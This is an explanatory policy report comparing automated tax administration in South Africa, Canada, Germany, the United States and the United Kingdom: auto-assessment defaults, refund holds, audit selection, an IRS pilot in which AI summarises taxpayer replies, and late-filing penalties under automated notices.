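Indian taxpayers fill in their own returns, and the rebate dispute arose because the software would not accept one of their figures. In South Africa, the tax authority fills in the figures and assesses millions of people who have not filed anything. They only have to check the result and correct any errors. Canada plans to send pre-filled returns to people on very low incomes, and a tax office in the German state of Hesse has tried posting proposed assessments to people who were late with their returns. The three schemes differ most in what the authority does when the taxpayer doesn't answer.

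### How South Africa's auto-assessment works

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) receives data from employers, banks, medical schemes, retirement funds and insurers. According to SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work*, it uses the data to fill in a return and calculate the tax, and issues the assessment if it is satisfied that both are correct. It does not auto-assess people whose personal details are incomplete or who have income, such as rent, that doesn't come from pay or investments. For 2026 it added some provisional taxpayers, who pay tax in instalments during the year, as SARS's *Changes for Filing Season 2026* (2026) explains.

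Between 1 and 12 July 2026, SARS was due to text or email the people it had selected for auto assessment. According to SARS's *Everything you need to know about Auto Assessments* (2026), the message tells them whether they will get a refund or have to pay. They have to log in to the website or the app to see the figures behind it. SARS automatically pays refunds of R100 (about €5) or more within 72 hours if nothing holds them up, so the money may arrive before they have checked the figures.

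This is already an assessment, though people often call it a draft. Section 95 of the Tax Administration Act, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Tax Administration Act, 2011*, lets SARS base an assessment on an estimate when a taxpayer has not submitted a return. To change the assessment, the taxpayer files a return with the correct information. SARS's *Extension of date to request a reduced or additional assessment* (2026) gave her until 23 October 2026, which is 114 days if her assessment was dated 1 July. Provisional taxpayers have until 22 January 2027.

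The extension does not cover assessments dated after 27 August. *A guide to SARS auto assessment 2025*, from findanaccountant.co.za, gives the ordinary limit as 40 working days, which from 27 August end on 23 October. If the same limit applied in 2026, people assessed after 27 August already had a deadline later than 23 October and did not need the extension.

If an auto-assessed taxpayer does nothing, SARS treats her silence as agreement and the assessment stands. But she still has to check that it is complete, and SARS tells people to file a return if it leaves out any of their income or deductions. The legal notice for the year, SARS's *Returns to be submitted by a person in terms of section 25* (2026), excuses her from filing only if SARS's records of her income, exemptions, deductions and rebates are complete and correct. If those records are incomplete and she doesn't file, she may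 have broken a filing duty that she thought SARS had lifted.

Tax Consulting SA's *SARS extends auto-assessment correction deadline* (2026) warns that a taxpayer cannot defend an error by pointing out that SARS issued the assessment. After the deadline, she may have to lodge a formal objection, with legal and factual grounds, and ask SARS to excuse the delay.

### Figures the taxpayer cannot edit

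The taxpayer can add what SARS did not know, such as a donation or freelance income, but she cannot change what a third party has reported. If her employer has put a colleague's bonus on her record, she has to ask the employer to correct the data and send it to SARS again. She then waits for confirmation, checks that the figure has changed, and files. If the employer is slow, she has less time to correct the assessment, and if the employer has closed down, there may be nobody to ask.

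This rule makes sense where the provider has made a mistake. It prevents people from typing in a lower salary, and it corrects the record at its source. It does not help the woman taxed on interest that her former husband kept, because the bank reported the right amount and has nothing to correct.

For one kind of transaction, SARS goes further. It rejects the whole return if a taxpayer declares a transfer between retirement funds for which SARS issued a tax directive, but the receiving fund has not confirmed the transfer. She has to contact the fund and can resubmit the return only after it reports the transfer. Unlike the Indian block, this check concerns a fact that the fund can confirm, not a disputed reading of the law.

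SARS also introduced a questionnaire in 2026 that lets people clarify possible problems as they file, and it expects to select fewer returns for verification as a result. The questionnaire asks for information when it is easiest to provide, while taxpayers have their papers in front of them, but people who accept an auto-assessment have no return to file.

### How many people edit, and what they complain about

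SARS auto-assessed 5 million people in 2024 and 5.8 million in 2025. By 30 September 2026 the number had passed 6.9 million, according to ITWeb's *SARS’s expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026). Between 1 July and 19 October, SARS paid R33 billion in refunds to 3.1 million taxpayers, 85% of them within 72 hours.

In July 2025, SARS announced that 99.6% of auto-assessments had gone through unchanged, which is the best-known figure for their accuracy. BusinessTech's *SARS gives R10.6 billion ‘gift’ to taxpayers* (2025) reported it on 18 July, but people who wanted to update their returns could file only from 21 July, according to Daily News' *SARS pay day* (2025). The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks because it cannot include changes made once filing opened.

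In June 2026, SARS commissioner Makhubu gave a lower figure of 98% for the same year, according to *Millions will get a tax SMS from SARS this July* (Dangazele, 2026). With 5.8 million assessments, that would mean about 116,000 people edited theirs, instead of 23,000. This figure measures how many people changed nothing, not how many assessments were right. If 5% of the assessments (290,000) were wrong, 174,000 people would have accepted a wrong result even if everyone who edited had found a real error. SARS could estimate the true number by checking a random sample of unedited assessments against people's own documents.

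Complaints in 2026 mostly concerned missing deductions. The accountant Davron Chanderdeo wrote on 6 July that he had already found six errors, including missing medical scheme and retirement contributions. He also described people who had paid provisional tax for the first time and were wrongly refunded the whole payment. Briefly's *There Are Going To Be Errors* (2026) quotes readers who said they had no idea how to check an assessment, including one who asked for a button to reject it.

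In Bizcommunity's *Trusting Sars auto-assessments could cost taxpayers refunds* (2026), Danielle Luwes, a tax director at the firm Hobbs Sinclair, says her firm regularly meets clients owed refunds they did not know about. It has also seen assessments that counted income twice or reported it wrongly, which made the tax bill too high. These cases show that errors happen in both directions, but they are weak evidence of how common errors are, because accountants see the people who seek help and are paid to help them.

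### Canada: a return that still needs a signature

Through SimpleFile, the Canada Revenue Agency already invites people with lower incomes and simple tax affairs to file by answering a few questions. The government now also plans to send out pre-filled returns. The agency would complete these from the slips that employers and benefit offices send it but, as the think tank IRPP explains, no return would be filed unless the recipient submitted it.

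A second plan, "deemed filing", would change that by having the agency file for some people who do not file themselves. The agency consulted the public on the plan in September and October 2025. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Automatic Tax Filing Consultation Report* counts 11,294 completed questionnaires on deemed filing and SimpleFile.

The government planned a pilot for autumn 2026, according to the Knowledge Bureau (2026), a Canadian tax education company. The programme is meant for people with very low incomes. From March 2027, the government would invite about a million people to review and approve a pre-filled return, and the programme would grow to about 5.5 million people by March 2029.

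The main limit on automatic filing is what the agency knows. *Simple on Paper, Complex in Practice* (Laurin, 2026), which the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) published in April, estimates that only about a third of Canadian returns can be fully automated. The rest need facts that the agency does not hold, such as the taxpayer's expenses and family circumstances. For example, the nurse's employer can report her new salary, but no third party reports what she paid the removal company.

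People on very low incomes may lose little if a pre-filled return omits an expense, because they owe little or no tax, but they can lose much more if it omits their family circumstances. Canada pays many benefits through the tax system, and the amount can depend on who lives in the household. If a mother has separated but the agency still counts her former partner's income, a pre-filled return could show her own pay correctly and still lead to the wrong benefit.

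Many people in this group currently get nothing because they do not file. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that automatic filing could be worth more than $2,000 a year to the average non-filer, according to CFJC Today's *Automatic tax filing could give the average non-filer more than $2K* (2026). In a May 2026 memo, Laurin doubts that the programme will reach the people who miss these benefits, arguing that the Canadians who most need them are the hardest for the tax system to reach. After allowing for people who file years late, he puts the true non-filing rate at 3.6%, or about 1.2 million people.

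A pre-filled return will not help someone whose address the agency doesn't have. It may not help someone who is afraid to open a letter from the tax office either, because she has to submit the return herself. Deemed filing could help her, but it would also create a risk that South Africans already face, which is that an incomplete return could take effect without her having read it.

### The pilot in Kassel

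In August 2025, the tax office in Kassel, a city in Hesse, began sending proposed income tax assessments for 2024. Particle.news' *Hesse Sends About 4,700 Prefilled Tax Proposals in Kassel Pilot* describes the procedure. The proposals went to people who had to file a return and would otherwise have received a reminder. The office based the proposals on data it already had from employers and insurers. Recipients could accept the proposal, correct it or file a full return. If they did not object within four weeks, the office issued a formal assessment.

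Not replying therefore had the same effect as in South Africa, but only after a delay. The recipient saw the figures before the assessment was made, so she could correct them without challenging a decision. However, she had only four weeks to do so, while a South African assessed in early July had more than three months. Someone with unusual circumstances could also file a full return and use its free-text field to get an official involved.

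Hesse's finance minister, Alexander Lorz, reported positive first reactions and planned an evaluation before deciding whether other tax offices could use the procedure in 2026. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether the proposals were complete, because a recipient may be pleased to avoid a tax return without knowing that it would have brought her a refund. A better evaluation would collect receipts from a sample of people who accepted the proposals and work out what a full return would have given them.

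The taxpayers' association VLH supported the pilot in principle but warned that it could put taxpayers at a disadvantage (Pappelbaum, 2025, *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun*). VLH helps its members with their tax returns, so it could lose business if assessments become automatic. But the risk is real, because employers and insurers do not know about every expense a person can deduct.

### Accepting a plausible draft

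Suppose a bookkeeper in Durban earned R300,000 from one employer and paid R12,000 directly into a retirement fund, but the fund did not report the payment to SARS. SARS assesses her from the data it has and finds that her employer withheld R1,800 too much. The last part of her income is taxed at 26%, so deducting the contribution would save her another R3,120, and her refund should be R4,920.

She checks the salary on her assessment against her payslips, finds it correct, and does not edit the assessment. Two days later, R1,800 arrives in her account, and SARS counts her among the people who accepted their assessment. Nothing in the assessment is false, and there is no mismatch for a risk filter to detect.

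Suppose SARS sends the same assessment to two other people. One has no missing items and is owed exactly R1,800. The other has R20,000 of freelance income that nobody reported, on which he owes R5,200, so he should pay R3,400 instead of getting a refund. The table shows what happens if all three stay silent under each default.

| | The draft takes effect | Nothing is filed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete draft | Nobody loses | She loses R1,800 |
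| Missing deduction | She loses R3,120 | She loses R4,920 |
| Missing income | The state loses R5,200 | The state loses R3,400 |

The bookkeeper is better off letting the draft take effect than filing nothing, even though the draft is wrong. If she submits a Canadian-style pre-filled return without noticing the gap, she is in the same position as in the first column. The freelancer gains from staying silent as long as SARS does not find the income. If it does, he must pay the tax and may also owe interest and a penalty.

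Referring every case in which the taxpayer doesn't reply to an official would hardly change the first column, because neither the retirement contribution nor the freelance work is in the file. Asking taxpayers about the likely gaps would help more. If the text message asked the bookkeeper whether she had paid into a retirement fund herself, she would know what to look for, although some people would not reply.

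### Comparing the gains with the losses

Auto-assessment can help one taxpayer and harm another with identical records, depending on what each would have done without it. The bookkeeper probably did not have to file at all, because she has one employer and earns less than R500,000. If she never used to file, she is R1,800 better off. If she used to file every year and claim her contribution, but stopped because SARS told her that nothing more was necessary, she is R3,120 worse off.

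With these invented figures, 174 people who would not have filed must gain R1,800 each to outweigh the losses of 100 people who would have claimed the R3,120. SARS does not publish either number, but it could estimate them by comparing people's auto-assessments with their earlier returns. Someone who claimed medical expenses every year and stopped at her first auto-assessment may have recovered from her illness, but if thousands of people stop claiming at that point, the assessment is the more likely cause.

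The balance of gains and losses is probably better in Canada's target group. One non-filer who receives $2,000 in benefits offsets the losses of ten people who each overlook a deduction worth $200. The same default could do more harm if the government extended it to people with higher incomes, who have more expenses to deduct and are more likely to file anyway.

The total also does not show who bears the loss. Dangazele quotes a South African who has filed since 2021, keeps records of all her medical expenses, and got a refund of nearly R80,000 last year. The readers who did not know how to check their assessments are more likely than she is to accept an incomplete one.

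An authority can reduce these losses and keep the gains if it lets the draft take effect and pays the refund, but gives the taxpayer several years to add a deduction by a simple form. It would then have to wait longer to treat the assessment as final, and it would need staff to deal with the late claims. Canada is already short of such capacity. According to the Knowledge Bureau, complex changes to a return take about 50 weeks there, against the tax agency's own standard of 20.

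## United States: held refunds, letters and the staff who read the replies

In South Africa, an assessment drafted by the tax authority is complete if the taxpayer does not respond. Americans fill in their own returns, and the effect of not responding depends on how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles the return. It can reject a doubtful return on arrival, correct it without an examination, hold the refund and write to the taxpayer, or open an examination. Employees have to read the replies to its letters, and the IRS lost 27% of its staff during 2025.

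### Four responses to a doubtful return

Suppose a warehouse worker in Ohio bought a new car in 2025 and paid $2,000 in interest on the loan. A deduction that began that year lets her subtract the interest from her taxable income if she puts the car's 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN) on her return, but she mistypes one character.

Rejecting the electronic return would suit this mistake best, because she would get an error code and could correct the VIN within minutes. But the check has to be right. For tax year 2023, the IRS wrongly rejected the returns of 225 people who claimed a credit for a used clean vehicle, because a filing rule required a form to be attached to one particular line. People whose returns are wrongly rejected can file on paper, although this takes longer. Indian taxpayers in the rebate dispute did not have that option.

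Once the IRS has accepted a return, it can correct certain mistakes under its "math error" authority. Section 6213 of the Internal Revenue Code lists these mistakes, including wrong sums and deductions above a fixed limit, and Congress has added others over the years. The IRS changes the tax and tells the taxpayer afterwards. If the taxpayer objects within 60 days, the IRS has to cancel the change and can then pursue the extra tax only through the ordinary procedure.

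When the IRS holds a refund, it has not yet decided how much tax is owed. Software stops the return before the refund is paid, and the taxpayer usually has to show that she was the one who filed it.

Most audits also take place by mail. The IRS's internal manual describes an automated system that opens simple cases, sends the letters and closes the cases if the taxpayer doesn't reply. A taxpayer who never replies can therefore lose a deduction without anyone at the IRS having examined the return.

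| | Who acts | What the taxpayer must do | If she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Software | Correct and resend the return, within five days if the filing deadline has passed | She has not filed |
| Math error correction | Mostly software | Object within 60 days | The correction stands |
| Held refund | Software, then staff if she phones, visits or writes | Verify her identity and her return | The refund stays on hold |
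| Examination by mail | Software or an examiner | Send documents, usually within 30 days | The IRS refuses the claim |

An examination takes longest but gives the taxpayer the best protection. The IRS must send her a formal notice before it can charge the extra tax, and she then has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court without paying first. After a math error notice, she keeps that right only if she objects in time.

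### The car-loan claims that got through

The IRS accepted 473,361 electronic returns for 2025 with questionable car-loan deductions, according to an audit dated 15 October 2026 by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. Cohen summarises the findings in *A Treasury watchdog flagged $977 million in questionable car loan interest deductions*, an article produced with AI assistance. The average questionable deduction was about $2,060, worth about $260 in tax at the auditors' rate of roughly 12.5%.

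The Treasury Department has counted over 1.4 million filers who claimed the deduction. Based on that count, about a third of the claims would be questionable, or a smaller share if more people had filed by the time of the audit.

The problems began at filing, when the IRS had no working check of the vehicle identification number against vehicle data, so returns with a missing or invalid number could pass. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office for taxpayers inside the agency, had warned in January that the new deductions would be hard to administer accurately during the filing season, according to the IRS (2026). Third-party data was also at its weakest, because although lenders generally have to report the interest they receive, the IRS had announced transitional guidance for 2025, the first year of the deduction.

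After accepting the returns, the IRS told the auditors that it could not fix them under the math error clause on deductions, which covers amounts above a fixed limit. If the warehouse worker had claimed $12,000, the IRS could have cut her deduction to the legal maximum of $10,000. A missing VIN raises the question of whether she qualifies for any deduction, which the clause does not cover. Congress did let the IRS treat such defects as math errors for the clean vehicle credit.

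Only examinations remained, and in August 2026 the IRS still had no defined plan for reviewing these returns. It has since agreed to develop one by 21 December. But it disagreed with two recommendations for new rules to reject claims with missing or invalid data, saying it had corrected the filing system on 22 February and released new technical specifications in August.

The IRS also disputed the estimate of $122.4 million in tax, because it counts every questionable deduction as improper and leaves out corrections that taxpayers make themselves. TIGTA answered that the figure was potential revenue and that it had not found every claim to be wrong. The IRS's objection has some merit. The warehouse worker's typing error would make her return questionable, although she owes nothing. If half the claims were like hers, the loss would be about $61 million.

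The IRS already has the power to write to everyone who filed one of these returns. A letter could ask for the correct VIN, which many people could find in the papers in their glove compartment. But if someone didn't reply, the IRS would have to open an examination over about $260 before it could refuse the deduction.

Congress could remove that difficulty by extending math error authority. The case for doing so is strong when the VIN field is blank, because the return shows that the number is missing and the taxpayer can supply it. The case is weaker when the IRS's vehicle data suggests that the car was assembled abroad. That data may be wrong, and a buyer who doesn't understand the notice, or never gets it, would then lose a deduction she was entitled to and her chance to go to the Tax Court before paying.

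### Refunds held for identity checks

A thief who has someone's Social Security number can file a false return in her name and collect the refund. TIGTA's *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026) describes how the IRS tries to prevent this. In the 2025 filing season, the IRS used 76 filters to select returns with features of known or suspected identity theft. It first tries to confirm a selected return from its own data, and it resolved 955,000 cases this way in 2024 and most of 2025. If it can't, it sends the taxpayer a letter, and she can verify her identity online, by phone, in person or by mail. The IRS sent 6.5 million of these letters over the same period.

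In 2024, 52% of the returns the filters selected were legitimate, down from an average of 59% for 2018 to 2022. Those 2.4 million legitimate returns were about 1.4% of all returns filed that year. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* reports that Jim Clifford, the IRS director responsible for this work, told a conference that the agency was "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted refund fraud of this kind. He did not explain what the figure measured. If it is the share of all returns that the filters treat correctly, about half the returns they stop could still be legitimate.

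Widening a filter can quickly lower its accuracy. In 2024, the IRS changed its filters to catch more returns with a feature that the published report blacks out. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. By these figures, about 62% of the additional returns were legitimate, so the overall rate of 50% understates how often the added selections were wrong.

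The IRS argues that a letter is less of a burden than a fraudulent return on a taxpayer's account, which currently takes about 18 months to sort out. A rough comparison supports this. The IRS confirmed 185,000 selected returns as identity theft in 2024. If each victim would otherwise have waited 18 months, the filters prevented 3.3 million months of waiting. They would have caused as much waiting if they had delayed each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns by six weeks.

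It is unclear whether the real delay was shorter, because TIGTA did not measure how long taxpayers took to verify their identity. Once they had, the IRS posted their returns in an average of 13 days. Some letters go to old addresses, and some people cannot get through the online check. The comparison also counts every month of waiting equally, though waiting can be harder for a family that needs the refund to pay off a winter heating bill.

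About 3.6 million people received late refunds in 2025, counting delays of every kind, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). They waited seven weeks on average if they had filed electronically and 14 weeks if they had filed on paper. Identity theft victims waited more than 21 months on average, which Collins, the Taxpayer Advocate, has called "unconscionable". She wants the agency to cut the wait to 90 days. Her mid-year report in 2026 still listed suspended returns and slow help for identity theft victims among the IRS's weak points, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*.

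These waiting times leave out people who never answer, and there may be many of them. Of the 4.4 million returns the filters selected in 2024, 2.4 million were legitimate and 185,000 were confirmed thefts. That leaves about 1.8 million in neither group, although the counts were not all taken on the same date. Many were probably filed by thieves, who have reason not to phone the IRS, but some may belong to people who never saw the letter. If a taxpayer cannot verify her identity, the IRS removes the return from processing and marks her account for possible identity theft.

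### Who gets examined

Even an examination that ends with no change burdens the taxpayer. Suppose a mother claims the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays money to people with low earnings, particularly those with children. The IRS asks her to prove that her son lived with her for more than half the year. She takes an afternoon off work to get a letter from his school, then another to see his doctor. The IRS accepts her claim three months later, but she has lost two afternoons' pay and had to wait for money she was owed.

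This burden falls unevenly. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They gave the disparity as a range because these estimates are imperfect.

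An important part of the gap came from the IRS auditing Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants. In the researchers' simulations, a model that selected returns with the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have selected Black EITC claimants at a higher rate. But models tended to widen the gap if they were designed to avoid audits that end with no change, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

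An authority's goal affects which returns it audits. In a hypothetical case, one return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error, and another has a 40% chance of containing a $20,000 error. An authority that wants few fruitless audits would pick the first, although the expected recovery is $450, compared with $8,000 for the second. That preference can affect racial groups differently even if the model isn't given taxpayers' race.

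The study concerns returns that are now more than a decade old, and a high audit rate does not prove that any particular audit was unjustified. It is also more practical for the IRS to audit credit claims, which it can check by mail, than a business owner's accounts, which may occupy an experienced auditor for months. Choosing credit claims saves the agency work, but it does not reduce the burden on the mother in Alabama who has to answer the letter.

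The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the IRS take more account of equity when it selects returns with such credits. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16 recommendations in that report and two other reports, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Fewer people to read the replies

The IRS began 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with about 74,000. Collins expected most taxpayers to notice little, because a return that passes every filter needs almost no staff time. The loss of staff affects people whose returns are stopped.

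Staff losses also change what the IRS does. El Cronista's *If you owe the IRS, Tuesday’s vote won’t save your paycheck*, citing an August 2026 audit, reports that the number of auditors and collectors fell from 27,217 to 19,612 in one year. Audits of people earning over $400,000 fell by 27%. Collection of unpaid bills held steady at $81.8 billion, mostly because automated letters bring in the money and need few workers. When staff are scarce, the IRS keeps the methods that need the fewest workers, which for examinations means mail. If the IRS responds to the losses by relying more on letters about small credits, the disparity that Elzayn and co-authors found could widen.

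IRS employees are already behind with the work that letters create. The agency's backlog grew from 1.9 million items at the start of the 2026 filing season to 2.4 million at the end of February, partly because of late programming, according to FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay*. More than 72% of the waiting amended returns, which taxpayers use to correct their own mistakes, were older than the IRS's target, but the programme that resolves errors on returns had nothing overdue. Staff worked 600,000 more hours of overtime in 2025 than in 2024, according to TIGTA.

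Even after an IRS employee opens a letter, it may not reach the right person. *IRS referrals get bogged down* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a taxpayer's inquiry can be delayed or lost when one IRS unit passes it to another. Meanwhile, the taxpayer cannot tell whether anyone is working on her case.

Treasury leaders expect AI to help offset the staff cuts, according to TIGTA (2025). The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, although 77 were still in development. But the cuts also removed people who build and check such systems. GAO found that the research unit alone had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS had not identified the skills it still needed, and its list of AI projects left out several tools that help build criminal cases. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

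The records on testing are thin as well. TIGTA examined five AI projects and found no testing documents for four of them, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said staff had checked the data but had not made written procedures a priority. The checks may well have been done, but without records, outsiders cannot confirm them and new employees cannot repeat them after the original team has left. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems as of November 2026.

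### The AI agent and the employee's file

That same month, Clifford described a pilot of agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps on its own. Machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data to find likely fraud. Once the taxpayer has replied, the new tool would organise the correspondence, read and summarise what she sent, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that people would still make the judgments. He gave no date for wider use, but said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas once tests showed that it worked.

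The tool could help people who are waiting. If an employee spends 20 minutes sorting a reply and five minutes deciding the case, having the tool do the sorting would let them decide several times as many cases. It might also find a useful document on page 30 that a tired reader would miss.

But the employee bases her decision on the file she gets. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), points out that the news report does not specify whether this file includes the taxpayer's original pages or only the summary. The report also does not specify whether the IRS keeps the summary and whether it tells taxpayers that software produced it.

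Suppose the mother in Alabama sends the letter from her son's school, which shows an old address, and a handwritten note. The note explains that they moved in with her sister in February and that the school never updated its records. The summary "school letter provided, address does not match" would be accurate, but it would leave out this explanation, which she had not been asked for on any form. An employee could judge the explanation if they saw the note, but one who saw only the summary would probably refuse the claim.

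An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement. The employee might notice a wrong school in the summary when she opens the letter, but she has no reason to look for a note that the summary leaves out. Automation bias could make her even less likely to check.

Showing the original pages beside the summary would help, especially if each statement in the summary linked to its source page. The agency could also require the employee to read the taxpayer's own explanation in full before refusing a claim. This would use some of the time the tool saves, but mostly in cases where a mistake would cost the taxpayer money. A summary may often be enough for approvals.

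Before extending the pilot, the IRS could measure how often the summaries leave out a decisive fact. One employee could assess each reply from the summary alone and another from the original pages, with a third examining every case in which they disagreed. The IRS would need to count refusals separately from overall accuracy. If 100,000 people sent in documents and the summary left out a decisive fact for 1% of them, the tool would look 99% accurate, but 1,000 people could be refused money they had already shown they were owed.

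## Late-filing penalties and personal excuses: United Kingdom, United States and Australia

In the IRS pilot, software prepares a file and an employee then decides the case. With late-filing penalties, a computer usually issues the penalty first, and an official considers the taxpayer's reasons only if she sends them in. The computer has the deadline and the date the return arrived, but no record of personal circumstances such as a stay in hospital.

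### A missed deadline in the United Kingdom

Suppose a self-employed gardener in Leeds earned £9,000 in the tax year 2025-26. She owes no income tax because she earned less than £12,570, but she still has to file a return. Even £1,000 of self-employment income can be enough to require one, according to Tax Policy Associates' *600,000 HMRC penalties issued to low-income earners who owe no tax* (2025). In mid-January 2027 she breaks her hip. She is still in hospital on 31 January and misses the filing deadline, so HMRC's computer charges her a £100 penalty.

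The penalty grows if she doesn't file. *Self-assessment penalties* (Grant, 2026) sets out the steps that still apply to most people for that year. For someone who owes no tax, these steps add up as follows.

| Time since the deadline | New penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £100 | £100 |
| 3 months | £10 a day for up to 90 days | up to £1,000 |
| 6 months | £300 | up to £1,300 |
| 12 months | £300 | up to £1,600 |

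At six and twelve months, people who owe tax pay a penalty of 5% of that tax if this comes to more than £300. Until 2011, a return that showed no tax to pay cancelled the penalty. Under the present law, the gardener still owes £100 even after her return shows that she owes nothing else.

In the United Kingdom, a taxpayer who files late can escape the penalty if she had a "reasonable excuse". The legislation doesn't define the term, but it excludes a lack of money, unless the cause was outside her control, and reliance on someone else, unless she took reasonable care. Once the excuse ends, she must file without unreasonable delay. In Perrin (2018), the Upper Tribunal told judges to establish what happened and then ask whether those facts were objectively a reasonable excuse for someone with the taxpayer's experience and in her situation.

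A hospital letter proves the dates of the gardener's stay, but an official still has to judge whether she could have filed from her bed with a phone. If she came home on 15 March and filed on 10 April, the official also has to judge whether that was too slow for someone on crutches.

She has 30 days from the penalty notice to appeal, so if HMRC dates it 18 February, she has five days left when she gets home. HMRC can accept a late appeal, but she would have to explain that delay too. She appeals first to HMRC, online or on a form, and if it refuses, she can go to the First-tier Tribunal. Tax Policy Associates (2023) describes tribunal appeals against late-filing penalties as very rare. An appeal to HMRC can succeed. A self-employed man living abroad commented on the 2025 article that HMRC had dropped his £100 penalty because he had been in hospital.

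### Who pays the penalties

Tax Policy Associates, a think tank founded by the former tax lawyer Dan Neidle, obtained HMRC's figures through freedom of information requests. Over five years, HMRC charged about 600,000 late-filing penalties to people who earned too little to owe income tax, some of whom received penalties year after year. The three highest-earning tenths of taxpayers received about 400,000 penalties between them.

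In 2020/21, people below the tax threshold received 184,000 of the £100 late-filing penalties, or 40% of the total, according to Tax Journal. AAT Comment's *Unfair treatment of low earners highlights the need for tax reform* reports that successful challenges cut that number by 30%, from about 180,000 to 126,000. A chart by Tax Policy Associates (2023) shows that people in the lowest-earning tenth appealed over 30,000 of their more than 90,000 penalties.

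The 30% is the share of all penalties that HMRC cancelled, not the share of appeals that succeeded. If half the people penalised had appealed, 60% of the appeals would have succeeded. A high success rate would be good news for the gardener, but it would also suggest that many people who did not appeal had a good excuse. That remains uncertain, because people with strong excuses are probably more likely to appeal.

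Tax Policy Associates heard from hundreds of people with penalties. Many had serious health problems, difficulty reading or no settled address, which can prevent someone from appealing as well as from filing. They chose to get in touch, so they may not be typical, but the income figures don't depend on who made contact. HMRC's standard letter doesn't make clear that HMRC can withdraw the penalties if the recipient did not need to file.

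One woman, whom the article calls Andrea, had suffered from mental health difficulties for years and never earned more than a few thousand pounds. After five years of missed returns, HMRC was demanding over £10,000, and the deadline for appealing had long passed. An official considered her circumstances only because her partner contacted Tax Policy Associates, which referred her to the charity TaxAid. HMRC then cancelled the whole debt.

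### The 2020 law on automated notices

Some taxpayers have challenged the automation itself. Under British law, "an officer" may require someone to file a return, and HMRC cannot charge a late-filing penalty without a valid notice to file. In several cases, taxpayers argued that a computer had sent the notice and that HMRC could not show that any officer had authorised it. In Rogers and Shaw (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that the notice did not have to name an officer, but that HMRC had to prove an officer's authority if the taxpayer disputed it.

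The government announced a new law in October 2019, and Parliament passed it as section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. HMRC itself may now do anything that tax legislation allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section applies as if it had always been in force, except where a taxpayer had won on this point before 11 March 2020.

The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) tested the new law. Marano did not file his 2012-13 return on time. HMRC's computer charged him £100 in February 2014, and after a later tax assessment of £5.7 million it added late-filing penalties of £574,422. HMRC produced little more than a microfiche record and a screenshot to show that an officer had been involved. The Upper Tribunal found this evidence insufficient, partly because HMRC might have outsourced the work, and would have decided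 for Marano under the old law. But it held that under section 103 HMRC only had to prove that the notices were its own. Marano accepted that they were, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal.

This protects public money from a technical defence unrelated to whether a person had filed on time or had a good reason not to. But section 103 is very broad and, unlike the Finnish rule, doesn't require a person to decide matters that need individual judgment. Its examples include the power to amend a return, which depends partly on an officer's judgment. Arguably, then, software is also allowed to reject the gardener's excuse.

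The judges did not decide whether the section allows a process with no human involvement, but they wrote that it "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". HMRC had no such system, so the remark was not needed to decide the case and is less binding on later courts. *AI in tax administration* (2025), an article in the British magazine Tax Adviser, treats the remark as another reason to doubt that HMRC could use AI for these decisions without new legislation. According to the article, HMRC thinks AI tools for automated decisions are still a few years away.

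### Points before fines

HMRC is moving to a system in which a missed filing deadline brings a penalty point instead of a fine. The system already covers people who have to join HMRC's digital record-keeping programme, and from April 2027 it will cover everyone who files an individual self-assessment return. Someone who files once a year pays £200 on reaching two points, and another £200 for each further deadline missed while they stay at that level. HMRC removes a single point automatically after 24 months. It can charge more if someone deliberately withholds information about tax due.

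If the gardener's accident happened under the new rules, she would get a letter about one point and pay nothing. She could appeal against the point, but she would lose little if she were too ill to do so. For someone like Andrea, who misses five annual returns in a row and owes no tax, the penalties would total £800 instead of up to £8,000 before interest.

The change comes too late for the 2027 accident. Which? reports that people outside the digital programme can get their first point in February 2029 at the earliest, and that the old rules will still apply to returns for earlier years, even those filed after the switch. Until then, two people who are equally late can face different penalties. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG, 2025) called this unfair, especially as one system is arguably harsher. That system covers most low earners, because the digital programme started with self-employed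 people and landlords with income above £50,000.

### The American questionnaire for excuses

Now suppose the gardener lives in Oregon and is in hospital on 15 April, the American deadline. If she owes no tax, she normally pays no late-filing penalty, because the IRS calculates it as a percentage of the unpaid tax. If she owes $2,000 and files and pays eight weeks late, the penalties come to roughly $200. The computer adds them when it processes her return. She can then ask for relief for "reasonable cause", which requires her to show that she took ordinary care but still could not file on time.

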